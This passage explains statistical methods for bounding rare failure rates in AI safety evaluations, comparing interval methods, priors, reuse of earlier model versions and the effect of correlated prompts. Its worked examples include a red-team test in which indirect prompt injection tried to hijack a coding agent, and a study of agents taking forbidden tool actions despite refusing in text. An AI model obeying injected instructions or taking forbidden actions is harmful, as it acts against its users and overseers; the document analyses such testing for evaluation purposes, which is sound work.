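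Winkler and colleagues also warn against using a cautious bound as if it were an estimate. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she was ill depended on the test's false positive rate. Using the rule-of-three bound for that rate gives a chance of just under 2%, while using the mean of a posterior based on expert advice gives 5.3%, so the "conservative" bound understated the chance that she was ill.

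Kerman's criticism of their prior is serious. Its first parameter, 0.042, is so close to zero that the prior has the same spike at zero as the Haldane prior. Kerman built a similar prior, Beta(0.042, 29.38), from 2 adverse events among 1,400 patients, then supposed that a new trial produced the same result. The prior still pulled the posterior towards lower rates, leaving only a 41% chance that the true rate was above the observed one, even though the trial was almost 50 times as large as the sample the prior was meant to represent.

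Kerman also found that Beta(0.224, 156.4) has the same mean and 95th percentile as Beta(0.042, 29.38). An expert who supplied only those two numbers would have no reason to prefer either prior. After 167 patients without a reaction, however, the first gives an upper bound of about 0.35% and the second about 0.11%. An informative prior therefore needs more support than two plausible-sounding judgements, and real counts are better because they determine both parameters.

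A more radical proposal allows for a failure rate of exactly zero, which every beta prior rules out. The statistician Harold Jeffreys suggested this, as *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation* (2020) describes. One version puts a 25% prior probability on a system that never fails and 25% on one that always fails, and spreads the remaining 50% evenly over the rates in between. After n trials without a failure, the probability that the system never fails is (n + 1)/(n + 3), or 99.3% for 300 trials. *On the Certainty of an Inductive Inference* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2024) proposes a variant.

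This prior is hard to defend for a language model. The model samples its responses at random, so most harmful responses have at least a tiny probability unless the sampling settings cut off unlikely tokens. The 99.3% is also high only because spreading the other 50% evenly puts nearly all of it on rates at which a model would almost certainly have failed at least once in 300 trials. The realistic alternative to a rate of zero is a rate such as 0.01%, and 300 trials without a failure barely distinguish the two.

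### Using results from an earlier model version

AI developers often have real counts, because they run the same evaluation on each new version of a model. Suppose the previous version failed 2 of 2,000 trials, with the same judge and with prompts from the same population, and the new version fails 0 of 300. With a uniform prior, the old trials give Beta(3, 1999), with an upper bound of 0.31%. Adding the new trials gives Beta(3, 2299) and a bound of 0.27%. The new trials alone would give a bound of 0.99%.

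The bound of 0.27% is meant to describe the new version, but 2,000 of the 2,300 trials behind it tested a different version. It is valid only if the two versions have the same failure rate. That is a strong assumption, since developers release new versions to change how a model behaves. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) lists the model's weights, system prompt, sampling settings, filters and routing among the things an assessment covers. It cites work by Chen and colleagues, who found substantial differences in behaviour between versions of ChatGPT only months apart.

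Reliability engineers know this problem from other systems. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) notes that assessors have long used the failure history of older systems, typically mechanical or hardware-only ones, and that software poses further challenges. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) warns that updating old data with new data as if nothing had changed makes the uncertainty artificially small.

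Zero failures in 300 new trials would be only weak evidence that the two versions are alike. If they are alike, the old results imply a 66% chance of that outcome. But a model with a failure rate of 0.5%, five times the old version's observed rate, would still pass all 300 trials 22% of the time, and the evaluator would then report a bound of 0.27%, which is too low. The failure rate would have to rise roughly tenfold, to 1%, for the chance of passing every trial to fall to 5%.

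The check is more useful when the new results conflict with the old ones. Suppose the new version fails 3 of 300 trials. The old results imply only about a 2% chance of three or more failures, which is a good reason to suspect that something has changed. An evaluator who combines the counts anyway gets an upper bound of 0.46%, less than half the new version's observed failure rate of 1%. The new trials alone give an upper bound of 2.56%.

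A common compromise is to count each old trial as a fraction of a trial. Kerman advises never taking earlier data at face value and reducing their weight to allow for differences between studies. For the clean result, the bound then depends on the weight as follows:

| Weight of each old trial | Old results as counted | 95% upper bound for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 failures in 2,000 | 0.27% |
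| 50% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.36% |
| 25% | 0.5 in 500 | 0.49% |
| 10% | 0.2 in 200 | 0.67% |
| 0% | none | 0.99% |

Even a 10% weight lowers the bound by a third, because the old trials still count as 200 of the 500 total. The evaluator can't determine from the 300 new trials whether 10% or 50% is right. The weight is a judgement about how much the model has changed, and a report that uses one should also give the bound without the old data so that readers can see how much the weight affects the result.

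The evaluator should also fix the weight before seeing the new results, and apply the same policy when the old results are bad. If the previous version had failed 20 of 2,000 trials, counting them in full would raise the bound for the new version to 1.26%. A developer who includes old trials only when they lower the bound will report bounds that are too low on average.

*Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* recommends modelling the change between systems, with experts judging how far the new system's reliability might differ from the old one's. It adds that uncertainty about the change will often outweigh the old data. That can easily happen here. If the evaluator's experts can't rule out that the new version fails five times as often as the old one, the old version's bound of 0.31% supports a limit of about 1.6% for the new version, which is higher than the limit from the 300 new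 trials alone.

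## How often each interval contains the true rate

For the same 300 trials with no failures, the Jeffreys prior gives an upper bound of 0.64% and the Clopper-Pearson method gives 0.99%. One way to choose between the methods is to simulate evaluations of models with known failure rates and count how often each method's interval contains the true rate.

### Simulations with independent questions

Bowyer and colleagues ran this kind of simulation for language model evaluations. They drew 100 success rates uniformly at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), which made 80,000 simulated evaluations. Each answer was right or wrong independently of the others. Subtracting both ends of an interval for the success rate from 100% gives the interval for the failure rate, so the results apply to both.

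With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals from the usual normal-approximation formula contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, so they missed it about 50% more often than they should have. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed data thousands of times to see how much the average varies, also fell short of 95%. When there are no failures, both methods give an interval of zero width. This happens with the bootstrap because resampling 300 passes always produces 300 passes.

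Wilson's interval and the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior had coverage close to the stated level at every sample size, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either one. The Clopper-Pearson interval's coverage never fell below the stated level, but they judged the interval too wide. They prefer Bayesian methods because these extend more easily to complicated designs, including evaluations with related questions.

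### Wilson's interval

Edwin Wilson published this interval in 1927. Like the usual formula, it relies on the bell curve, but instead of estimating the spread from the observed rate, it tests each candidate rate p using the spread that p itself would produce. A candidate survives if

|p̂ − p| ≤ z × √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p̂ is the observed rate and z is 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, whose two solutions are the ends of the interval:

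( p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

When an evaluation finds no failures in n trials, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to z²/(n + z²). Its upper limit can be higher or lower than the Clopper-Pearson limit, depending on the confidence level. For 300 trials, the two-sided 95% Wilson interval is 0% to 1.26%, slightly wider than the Clopper-Pearson interval of 0% to 1.22%. For a one-sided 95% bound, z is 1.645 and the Wilson limit is 0.89%, which is lower than the Clopper-Pearson limit of 0.99%.

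Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, point out that the midpoint of the 95% Wilson interval is almost exactly (k + 2)/(n + 4), the observed rate after adding two failures and two passes. This pulls the interval away from zero, which helps when there are no failures but can make the lower limit too high when there is one. With 1 failure in 300 trials, the Wilson interval runs from 0.059% to 1.86%, while the Clopper-Pearson interval starts at 0.008%.

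Suppose a model's true failure rate is 0.058%. Even one failure puts the lower limit of the 95% Wilson interval above that rate, so the interval contains it only when the evaluation records no failures, which happens 84% of the time. Running more trials moves this dip in coverage to a lower rate but doesn't remove it. Agresti and Coull found the same minimum of about 84% at a rate near 0.2% with 100 trials. The error is fairly harmless for a safety evaluator, because the interval makes the model look slightly worse than it is.

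### What the average leaves out

The uniform-prior interval was bound to average 95% coverage in the main simulation, apart from simulation noise, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian method assumes as its prior. Among simulated evaluations with the same sample size and number of failures, the true rates follow the posterior distribution, so a 95% interval contains 95% of them. This holds for every number of failures and every sample size.

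Such an average also depends very little on how a method performs when failures are rare. Of 100 rates drawn evenly between 0% and 100%, only about one will be below 1%, and there is less than a 10% chance that any will be below 0.1%. A method could fail completely at these low rates without visibly changing the average.

The usual formula's intervals contain the true rate 92.5% of the time on average, but much less often when failures are very rare. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, about 90% of evaluations with 100 trials have no failures. The formula then gives an interval containing only zero, which misses the true rate, so its coverage is under 10%.

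At still lower rates, the recommended Bayesian interval does worse. Bowyer and colleagues' code calculates an equal-tailed interval. With 300 trials, the lower limit of this interval is never below 0.0084%. If a model's true failure rate is 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000, every interval the method can produce lies above that rate, so coverage is 0%, although average coverage over all rates is still 95%. Brown and colleagues found the same problem with the equal-tailed Jeffreys interval and fixed it by setting the lower limit to zero when there are no failures.

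Bowyer and colleagues checked what happens when the true success rates come from a distribution other than the uniform prior used in the analysis. They tried Beta(10, 10), Beta(100, 20) and Beta(20, 100), which centre on success rates of 50%, about 83% and about 17% respectively. The mismatch mainly made the Bayesian intervals too wide, and the problem shrank fairly quickly as the number of questions grew. They also simulated 3,000 datasets at each of three fixed success rates, 50%, 80% and 95%, and got much the same results.

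These tests are good evidence that the uniform prior works well even when it doesn't match the actual distribution of failure rates, as long as failures are common. But the lowest fixed failure rate tested was 5%, which is 50 times as high as 0.1%, and the three beta distributions almost never produce a rate below 5%. The tests therefore don't cover the rates that usually matter when a safety evaluation finds no failures.

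### Coverage at one low rate

If a model's true failure rate is 0.7%, an evaluation with 300 trials has a 12% chance (0.993³⁰⁰) of finding no failures. With no failures, the Jeffreys upper bound is 0.64%, which is below the true rate. With one failure the bound is 1.30%, and it rises with each further failure, so it is wrong only when there are no failures. Its coverage at this rate is therefore 88%. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound is at least 0.99% for any number of failures, so at this rate it is always correct.

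The same calculation at other rates gives the coverage of one-sided 95% bounds for 300 trials:

| True failure rate | Chance of a clean result | Clopper-Pearson | Wilson | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.7% | 12% | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| 0.95% | 5.7% | 100% | 94% | 94% |
| 1.3% | 2.0% | 98% | 98% | 90% |
| 1.5% | 1.1% | 99% | 94% | 94% |

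The Jeffreys bound has its lowest coverage, 85%, just above a true rate of 0.64%. Wilson's coverage never falls below about 93% at the rates in this table. The uniform-prior bound has the same coverage as Clopper-Pearson at all six rates. Its coverage falls below 95% only slightly, and only in narrow ranges of true rates, such as between 0.990% and 0.994%. The uniform prior is therefore much safer for upper bounds on rare failure rates than Bowyer and colleagues' simulations could have shown.

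The Jeffreys bound can be less reliable after a clean result than its average accuracy suggests. If true failure rates were spread evenly between 0% and 1%, the bound would be correct 96.8% of the time, which is above its stated level. But all of its errors would follow clean results, and about 10% of the bounds from clean evaluations would be too low. That 10% is the more relevant figure for an evaluator who is about to publish a clean result.

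### Average or guaranteed coverage

Statisticians have argued for decades about whether a 95% interval should contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, or about 95% of the time on average. Agresti and Coull argue for the average because they think most people who use a 95% interval take it to describe typical performance over many problems, while the formal definition concerns the worst case.

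The exact method does poorly on that criterion. When they averaged coverage over all rates with equal weight, 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals had coverage of 99.0% with 5 trials and 96.5% with 100. Wilson's interval had 95.5% and 95.1%, and the usual formula had 64.1% and 92.2%. The 92.2% is close to the 92.5% that Bowyer and colleagues found by simulation many years later.

Agresti and Coull acknowledge that the Wilson interval's coverage dips near zero, but reply that this affects very few rates. With 100 trials, coverage is below 90% for only 0.2% of the range from 0% to 100%. Their argument is good if the true rate could be anywhere in that range, but weak in safety testing, because developers train their models to have failure rates close to zero. A large share of the models tested may therefore have rates in or near the affected region.

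Brown and colleagues also favour average accuracy, but they show how unstable coverage can be at a single rate. If the true rate is 0.5%, the usual 95% formula has coverage of 94.5% with 591 trials and 79.2% with 592. With one failure in 591 trials, the interval just reaches 0.5%, but with one failure in 592 it stops just short. An evaluation of this size has about a 15% chance of exactly one failure, and in all of those cases the extra trial makes the interval miss the true rate. Coverage recovers to 94.8% at 953 trials and then drops to 85.2% at 954.

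Brown and colleagues recommend alternatives, including the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals, that are much steadier except very close to 0% and 100%. They offer modified versions for those extremes. Although the two-sided Jeffreys interval is designed for average accuracy, its modified version uses the exact Clopper-Pearson upper limit when there are no failures, which removes the kind of error in the 0.7% example. Brown and colleagues felt "somewhat ambivalent" about these changes because other corrections would have been possible.

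Two of the comments published with their paper object to giving up the guarantee. George Casella wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%!" Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta objected to treating too much coverage as equal in harm to too little. In their example with 25 trials, two of the shorter exact intervals were sometimes narrower than even Wilson's, especially at low and high rates.

Brown and colleagues replied that the exact alternatives could still be about 8% to 10% wider than the intervals they recommended. More basically, they argued that most statistical models are only approximately true, so the guarantee of "at least 95%" is usually approximate too. They conceded that the binomial model is sometimes an exception.

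The binomial model rarely holds exactly in AI evaluations, because prompts are often related and judges make mistakes. This weakens the Clopper-Pearson guarantee. But related prompts usually make an upper bound too low, and a method whose bound is already too low under ideal conditions adds to the error. An imperfect model is therefore a poor reason for a safety evaluator to choose the less cautious bound.

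Most of this debate concerns two-sided intervals, but an interval can contain the true rate about as often as it should and still have an inaccurate upper bound. Brown and colleagues note that the errors at the two ends of Wilson's interval partly cancel, so it can miss too often on one side and too rarely on the other while its total miss rate stays close to 5%. In large-sample theory, the Jeffreys interval has better one-sided accuracy, but 300 trials at a failure rate of 0.7% produce an average of only 2.1 failures, which is too few for that theory to help.

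### Width relative to the rate

Coverage alone isn't enough to judge a method, because an interval from 0% to 100% always contains the true rate. Width matters too, and for rare failures the useful measure is width relative to the true rate. A margin of ±1 percentage point is precise if a model fails 40% of the time but nearly useless if it fails 0.1% of the time.

In *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, McGrath and Burke (2021) divide the margin of error, which is half the interval's width, by the rate to get a relative margin. They recommend a relative margin between 10% and 50%. For a rate of 0.1%, a relative margin of 50% means an interval of roughly 0.05% to 0.15%.

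Planning a sample size around a fixed margin of error can give poor coverage when failures are rare. Evaluators commonly assume a rate of 50%, the worst case for the usual formula, and choose a margin of 4 percentage points, which requires about 600 trials. If the true rate is 10%, the resulting 95% intervals contain it 94.5% of the time. If the true rate is 0.1%, they contain it only 45.2% of the time, because more than half of the evaluations produce no failures and the formula then gives an interval containing only zero.

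Requiring a relative margin is almost the same as requiring a certain number of failures. Rearranging the usual formula gives

expected failures = n × p ≈ (1.96 / relative margin)²

for small p. A relative margin of 50% needs about 15 failures, 40% needs about 24, and 10% needs about 384. These numbers hardly depend on how rare the failures are, although rarer failures take more trials to collect. In the example with a rate of 0.7% and 300 trials, the 2.1 expected failures give a relative margin of about 135%, so the margin is larger than the rate it is meant to measure.

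McGrath and Burke compared four methods: the usual formula, Clopper-Pearson, Wilson and Agresti-Coull, which applies the usual formula to adjusted counts. With a relative margin of 50% or less, the four had similar coverage but required different numbers of trials. For a rate of 0.1% and a relative margin of 40%, the usual formula required 24,000 trials, Wilson's method 25,000 and Clopper-Pearson 34,000.

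The methods agree under this requirement because an evaluation with 15 or more expected failures will almost never produce none. They disagree most when an evaluation has produced too few failures to estimate the rate with useful precision.

### Certification, comparison and tracking

Guaranteed coverage suits certification, where someone makes a decision about one model and a bound that is too low can let an unsafe model through. Good average coverage across models with other failure rates doesn't prevent that error. Suppose a customer requires a 95% upper bound below 0.65% on the failure rate. With the Jeffreys bound, 300 trials without a failure are enough, and a model with a true failure rate of 0.7% has a 12% chance of passing. With Clopper-Pearson, the developer needs 460 trials without a failure, and the same model has a 4% chance of passing.

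The guarantee matters even more when a larger safety argument combines several bounds. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) presents software that blocks unsafe actions by autonomous systems, such as an aircraft that uses a camera to follow a runway's centreline. The neural network that interprets the images sometimes makes mistakes. Scarbro and Mangal use Clopper-Pearson intervals to bound the rate of each kind of mistake, then add up the intervals' maximum chances of missing the true rate to get a confidence level for the whole set. This requires a guaranteed maximum for each interval's chance of missing, which average coverage can't provide.

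Average accuracy suits comparisons between many models, where no single interval decides the outcome. *LatentMD* (Lee and Kang, 2026) tested nine language models on correctly marking where blocks of code begin and end, and reported failure rates with 95% Wilson intervals. In some conditions, models failed on all 180 prompts, which gave an interval from 97.9% to 100%. Clopper-Pearson would have given 98.0% to 100%. The choice of method could not have affected the paper's main comparisons, such as the rise in correct outputs from 7.2% to 37.0% when the model used a different symbol to mark the outer block.

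Wilson's interval is also a sensible choice for tracking a failure rate across releases. It has a simple formula, starts at zero when no failures are observed, and has coverage close to 95% for most true rates. The uniform-prior interval also works if the evaluator uses its one-sided or highest-density form for rare failures. Using the same method for every release prevents a change of method from being mistaken for a change in the model.

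A developer should recalculate a limit made for tracking before using it for certification. For example, if a developer's internal chart shows a one-sided Wilson limit of 0.89% after 300 clean trials, the developer can't use that limit to give a customer a guaranteed bound of 0.9%.

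## What correlated prompts do to a clean result

All the intervals compared so far assume independent trials. But evaluators often run each scenario several times or write many versions of one prompt, and related trials tend to have the same outcome. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test with repeated scenarios. In auto mode, a classifier instead of the user decides whether Claude Code, the company's coding agent, may take each action. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, tried to hijack the agent through indirect prompt injection, which hides instructions in material that the agent reads while working. The firm ran 72 scenarios, which Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. None of the 720 attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

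For each model, 0 successes in 720 independent trials would give an upper bound of 0.42%. Counting each scenario as a single trial gives 0 in 72 and an upper bound of 4.1%. The right bound depends on which scenarios the claim is about and on how closely the ten runs of each scenario agree.

### Where the correlation comes from

A **cluster** is a group of related trials, such as variants of one template or repeated runs of one scenario. Kaur notes that benchmark authors typically generate their prompts from a modest number of templates and families of paraphrases. Suppose a template asks for dangerous instructions as part of a bedtime story. If safety training has taught the model to refuse that trick, it will probably refuse most versions of the story, whatever the dangerous subject. If training missed the trick, the model may fail on many of the versions.

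Repeated runs are even more alike, because the prompt doesn't change. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) describes reruns of a fixed set of safety prompts with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. Between 12% and 58% of the responses were identical across runs, but the judge's verdict changed for only 1.0% to 4.3% of the items. A second run therefore added very little information.

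Large experiments often combine several of these sources. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested whether AI agents take forbidden actions through software tools even when they refuse in text. They wrote 42 jailbreak scenarios and ran each with three system prompts, two wordings, three monitoring modes and three repetitions. In two of the monitoring modes, the model received the same input. Each model therefore had 756 trials on 42 scenarios under each system prompt.

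Cartagena and Teixeira report Clopper-Pearson intervals, which assume independent trials. If one of those sets of 756 trials had no failures, the usual upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.40%. Treating each of the 42 scenarios as one trial would raise the bound to 6.9%.

### Intraclass correlation and effective sample size

The **intraclass correlation**, written ρ, is the correlation between the outcomes of two trials in the same cluster. It is 0 if the trials are independent and 1 if they always have the same outcome. Suppose each scenario has its own failure rate P, the average of P over the population of scenarios is μ, and runs of one scenario are independent once the scenario is fixed. Then

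ρ = Var(P) / ( μ(1 − μ) )

The numerator is the variance of the failure rate across scenarios, and the denominator is the variance of a single outcome. If a run fails, the chance that another run of the same scenario also fails is μ + ρ(1 − μ). When failures are rare, this is approximately ρ, so with a correlation of 0.5, a scenario that has just failed will fail again about half the time.

The overall failure rate does not determine ρ. In the test by Trajectory Labs, 42 of 720 attacks (5.83%) succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex with automatic review. Those successes could have come from 42 scenarios that each worked once, or from four that worked every time and a fifth that worked twice. The estimate of ρ would be about zero in the first case and above 0.9 in the second. Anthropic's post gives no counts by scenario, so readers can't tell which is closer to the truth.

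The **design effect** is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of the estimated failure rate. For clusters of m trials, the formula takes only a few steps to derive. Let σ² be the variance of one outcome. The variance of a cluster's total is the sum of the m individual variances, mσ², and the m(m − 1) covariances between different trials, each equal to ρσ². Independent trials would give mσ² alone, so the ratio is

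design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The **effective sample size** is the total number of trials divided by the design effect:

effective sample size = n / ( 1 + (m − 1)ρ )

A small correlation can substantially reduce the effective sample size when clusters are large. In Kaur's example, 25 prompts per template with ρ = 0.1 give a design effect of 3.4, so the effective sample size is 29% of the number of prompts. If ρ is 1, the effective sample size equals the number of clusters.

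If runs of the same scenario have a correlation ρ above zero, repeating the scenario eventually adds almost no information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) points out that the effective sample size of one cluster can never exceed 1/ρ, however many trials it contains. If ρ is 0.5, a thousand runs of one scenario provide less information than two independent trials. For language models used as judges, the paper found correlations between 0.50 and 0.93 among ten ratings of the same item, which made them equivalent to 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

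### Claims about a fixed list of prompts

An evaluator may only want to know the average failure rate over the prompts in the test. Differences between prompts then do no harm to the upper bound after a clean result. Let p₁ to pₙ be the failure rates in n independent trials, with repeated runs of one prompt having the same rate, and let p̄ be their average. The chance of a clean result is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) ≤ (1 − p̄)ⁿ

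This is the inequality between the geometric and arithmetic means, applied to the pass rates, so the binomial upper bound remains valid.

For the Claude Code test, the 0.42% bound is valid for the average success rate of these attacks across the 72 scenarios, provided that repeated runs of each scenario are independent. The bound for any single scenario is much weaker, because an attack that succeeds 26% of the time would still fail in all ten runs about 5% of the time.

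In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) show that a model can be capable of a response that never appears in many samples from the same prompt. They gave a model competition mathematics problems and sampled 128 answers to each. It never solved 25 of them, but when they repeated the process with the model unchanged, it solved seven of those 25 once each. These events were correct answers rather than safety failures, but sampling can also miss a harmful response that occurs once in several hundred runs.

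Repeated runs may not be independent either. Xu and colleagues ran 200 mathematics problems twice with greedy decoding. Between the two runs, 16 verdicts changed when the server handled 64 requests at a time, and four changed when it handled them one by one. Other requests on the server can therefore affect an outcome, and runs sent together could be partly affected in the same way. Sending the runs at different times, each in a fresh session, makes independence more plausible.

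### Claims about a wider population of prompts

Most safety claims are about prompts beyond those in the test. For these claims, the 72 scenarios are a sample, and the evaluator has to account for the chance that the sample left out the scenarios on which the model fails.

Suppose that 1% of scenarios always produce a failure and the other 99% never do, so the average failure rate is 1%. A random sample of 72 scenarios has a 48% chance of containing none of the bad ones (0.99⁷²), and running each scenario ten times, or a thousand, doesn't change that. With 720 independent trials at the same average rate, the chance of a clean result would be 0.07%. An evaluator who ran each of the 72 scenarios ten times and treated the runs as independent would, in nearly half of such evaluations, report an upper bound of 0.42%, which is below the true rate of 1%.

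Clustering has this effect whatever the distribution of failure rates. Draw a scenario at random with failure rate P and run it m times. Given P, the chance of no failures is (1 − P)ᵐ, and averaging over the population gives E[(1 − P)ᵐ]. For m of two or more, the curve (1 − p)ᵐ is convex, meaning that it bends upwards. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average, so

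E[(1 − P)ᵐ] ≥ (1 − μ)ᵐ

Unless every scenario has the same failure rate, a scenario is more likely to pass all m runs than it would be if the runs were independent trials at the average rate. An evaluation with R independently drawn scenarios is clean with probability E[(1 − P)ᵐ]ᴿ, where P is a scenario's failure rate, so the ratio of this probability to the one for independent trials grows with every scenario.

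This differs from the result for a fixed list, where unequal failure rates make a clean result less likely. A test on a fixed list always includes the bad prompts, so a list of 100 prompts with one that always fails can never pass. If the 100 prompts are instead sampled from a population in which 1% always fail, there is a 37% chance that the sample contains no bad prompts.

Running each prompt once avoids the problem if the prompts are independent random draws. With 720 different scenarios and one run of each, 0.42% would be a valid bound for the population. This design would take the same number of runs as the actual test, but writing ten times as many good scenarios could take far more work.

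### The scenario-level bound

If the scenarios are independent draws, the evaluator can get a valid bound for the population without knowing ρ. A scenario can't pass ten runs more often than it passes the first one, so (1 − P)¹⁰ is never larger than 1 − P. Combining this with Jensen's inequality puts the chance of a clean result between two limits:

(1 − μ)⁷²⁰ ≤ chance of a clean result ≤ (1 − μ)⁷²

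If μ is above 4.1%, the right-hand side is below 5%, so the chance of a clean result is also below 5%. The 4.1% bound therefore keeps its 95% guarantee however strongly the ten runs of a scenario are correlated, even if they are not independent once the scenario is fixed.

Without information about how strongly prompts within a scenario are correlated, a clean result on 72 scenarios can't support a 95% upper bound below 4% on the failure rate. If 4% of scenarios always failed and the rest never did, a sample of 72 would be clean 5.3% of the time, so a method that reported a bound below 4% after every clean sample would be wrong more often than the 5% that a 95% bound allows.

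The method also works when there are failures. The evaluator counts the scenarios with at least one failure and calculates the Clopper-Pearson bound for that count out of 72. One such scenario gives an upper bound of 6.4%, whether it failed once or ten times. The bound is on the share of scenarios that would fail at least once in ten runs. The average failure rate per run can't be higher than that share, so the bound applies to it too.

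Testing more models on the same scenarios doesn't lower the scenario-level bound. The three Claude models together had no successful attacks in 2,160 trials, which would give an upper bound of 0.14% on their average rate if the trials were independent. But all the trials used the same 72 scenarios, so any type of attack missing from the sample was missing for all three models, and the scenario-level bound remains 4.1%.

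The scenarios themselves may also be related. If an evaluator wrote the 72 scenarios by making six versions of each of 12 attack ideas, the independent units would be the 12 ideas, and the bound would be 22%. Similarly, if the 300 prompts in the running example are ten variants each of 30 templates, the bound on the failure rate for the wider population of templates rises from 0.99% to 9.5%.

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) makes this choice explicit in its test of how often an automated evaluator detects a signal that isn't there. It found no false detections for 20 physical components, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the false detection rate. Dividing the same data more finely gives 0 in 54 and a bound of 5.4%. The paper bases its safety claim on the 13.9%, which is below the 20% limit set in advance, and treats the finer count as descriptive only.

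For the Claude Code test, even the 4.1% bound assumes that the 72 scenarios are independent draws from a well-defined population. That assumption is hard to check, and nobody has shown that it holds for these scenarios, which came from attacks Trajectory Labs optimised against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7. The bound does not cover other kinds of attack.

### Bounds for correlations between 0 and 1

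The bounds of 0.42% and 4.1% correspond to correlations of 0 and 1. For correlations in between, the evaluator needs to make an assumption about how failure rates vary between scenarios. The usual choice is the **beta-binomial model**, in which each scenario's failure rate comes from a beta distribution with parameters a and b. The average rate is μ = a/(a + b) and the correlation is ρ = 1/(a + b + 1).

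*A Bayesian Hierarchical Hurdle Beta-Binomial Model for Survey-Weighted Bounded Counts* (2026), a paper about childcare enrolment, gives the model's probability of zero events as a product. Written in terms of ρ, with one factor for each run j from 0 to m − 1, it is

P(no failures in m runs) = product of [ 1 − μ(1 − ρ) / (1 − ρ + jρ) ]

Each factor is the chance that the next run passes, given that the first j runs did. The upper bound is the μ at which this product, raised to the 72nd power, equals 5%. The table compares it with the bound from putting the effective sample size into the formula for independent trials:

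| Correlation ρ | Effective sample size | Beta-binomial bound | Bound from effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.42% | 0.42% |
| 0.1 | 379 | 0.59% | 0.79% |
| 0.3 | 195 | 0.96% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| 0.9 | 79 | 3.2% | 3.7% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.1% | 4.1% |

The two columns differ because the design effect measures the increase in variance, while the bound after a clean result depends on the chance of seeing no failures. Correlated failures cluster within scenarios, and a scenario that fails eight times out of ten adds much more to the variance than one that fails once, but either rules out a clean result. The design effect therefore overstates how much evidence a clean result loses.

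In a beta-binomial model with ρ = 0.5, the chance that the next run fails drops to half its initial value after one pass, a third after two, and a tenth after nine. For a low failure rate, ten runs are therefore equivalent to about 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/10 = 2.9 independent trials. Dividing ten by the design effect of 5.5 gives only 1.8.

Kaur calls putting the effective sample size into a binomial formula "a first-order heuristic" and recommends a beta-binomial model instead. The Clopper-Pearson method also requires a whole number, which the effective sample size usually isn't. Both objections are fair, but after a clean result, if failures are rare and ρ is known, the shortcut gives an upper bound on the failure rate that is too high rather than too low.

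The reason is a form of the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. If S is the number of failures in a cluster, the chance of at least one failure is no smaller than E[S]² / E[S²]. For rare failures, this is about mμ divided by the design effect. So a cluster is at least about as likely to produce a failure as m divided by the design effect independent trials would be. This holds even if failure rates don't follow a beta distribution.

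The beta-binomial bound depends on how failure rates are distributed across scenarios. Suppose about 4% of scenarios fail half the time and the rest never fail. The average failure rate is then about 2.1%, and ρ is about 0.5. A test with 72 scenarios and ten runs of each would show no failures about 5% of the time. The beta-binomial bound after such a result would be 1.4%, which is below the average failure rate. The bound from the effective sample size, 2.3%, would still be above it. An evaluator who knows ρ but not the distribution of failure rates should prefer the higher bound.

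In practice, the evaluator doesn't know ρ either, and can't estimate it from a clean result. Kaur's reporting template calls for either a correlation estimated from the evaluation or an upper bound on it. If every trial passed, outcomes don't vary between or within scenarios, so the evaluator can only report an upper bound. Any value of ρ below 1 has to come from other tests or from a judgement the evaluator can defend.

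### Correlations measured on capability tests

The best measurements of ρ come from tests of ability. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) studied GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark with many versions of each school mathematics problem, generated from a template. The median estimate of ρ for versions of the same template was 0.74.

Qiu then drew sets of 100 problems from different numbers of templates and calculated ordinary 95% intervals, which treat the problems as independent:

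| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% |

The intervals were about 13.5 percentage points wide in every row, even though the scores varied more from one set to the next as the problems became concentrated on fewer templates. With ten templates, the intervals missed the true score almost half the time. Adding problems to the same templates would barely have helped. Qiu calculates that going from five to ten problems per template reduces the standard deviation by only about 2%.

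The 0.74 is a correlation between scores averaged over 16 attempts at each problem. Averaging removes much of the randomness in individual attempts, so the correlation between single attempts would be lower. Evaluators who run each prompt once would need to adjust for this before using 0.74 in the design-effect formula.

Qiu found much weaker correlation in SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. The median ρ for tasks from one project was 0.034 across 129 AI systems. Even this weak correlation lowered coverage when clusters were large, from 95% for 40 randomly chosen tasks to 83% for 40 from one project. The correlation also varied between systems, mostly from 0.007 to 0.073, so a value measured on one system may not suit another.

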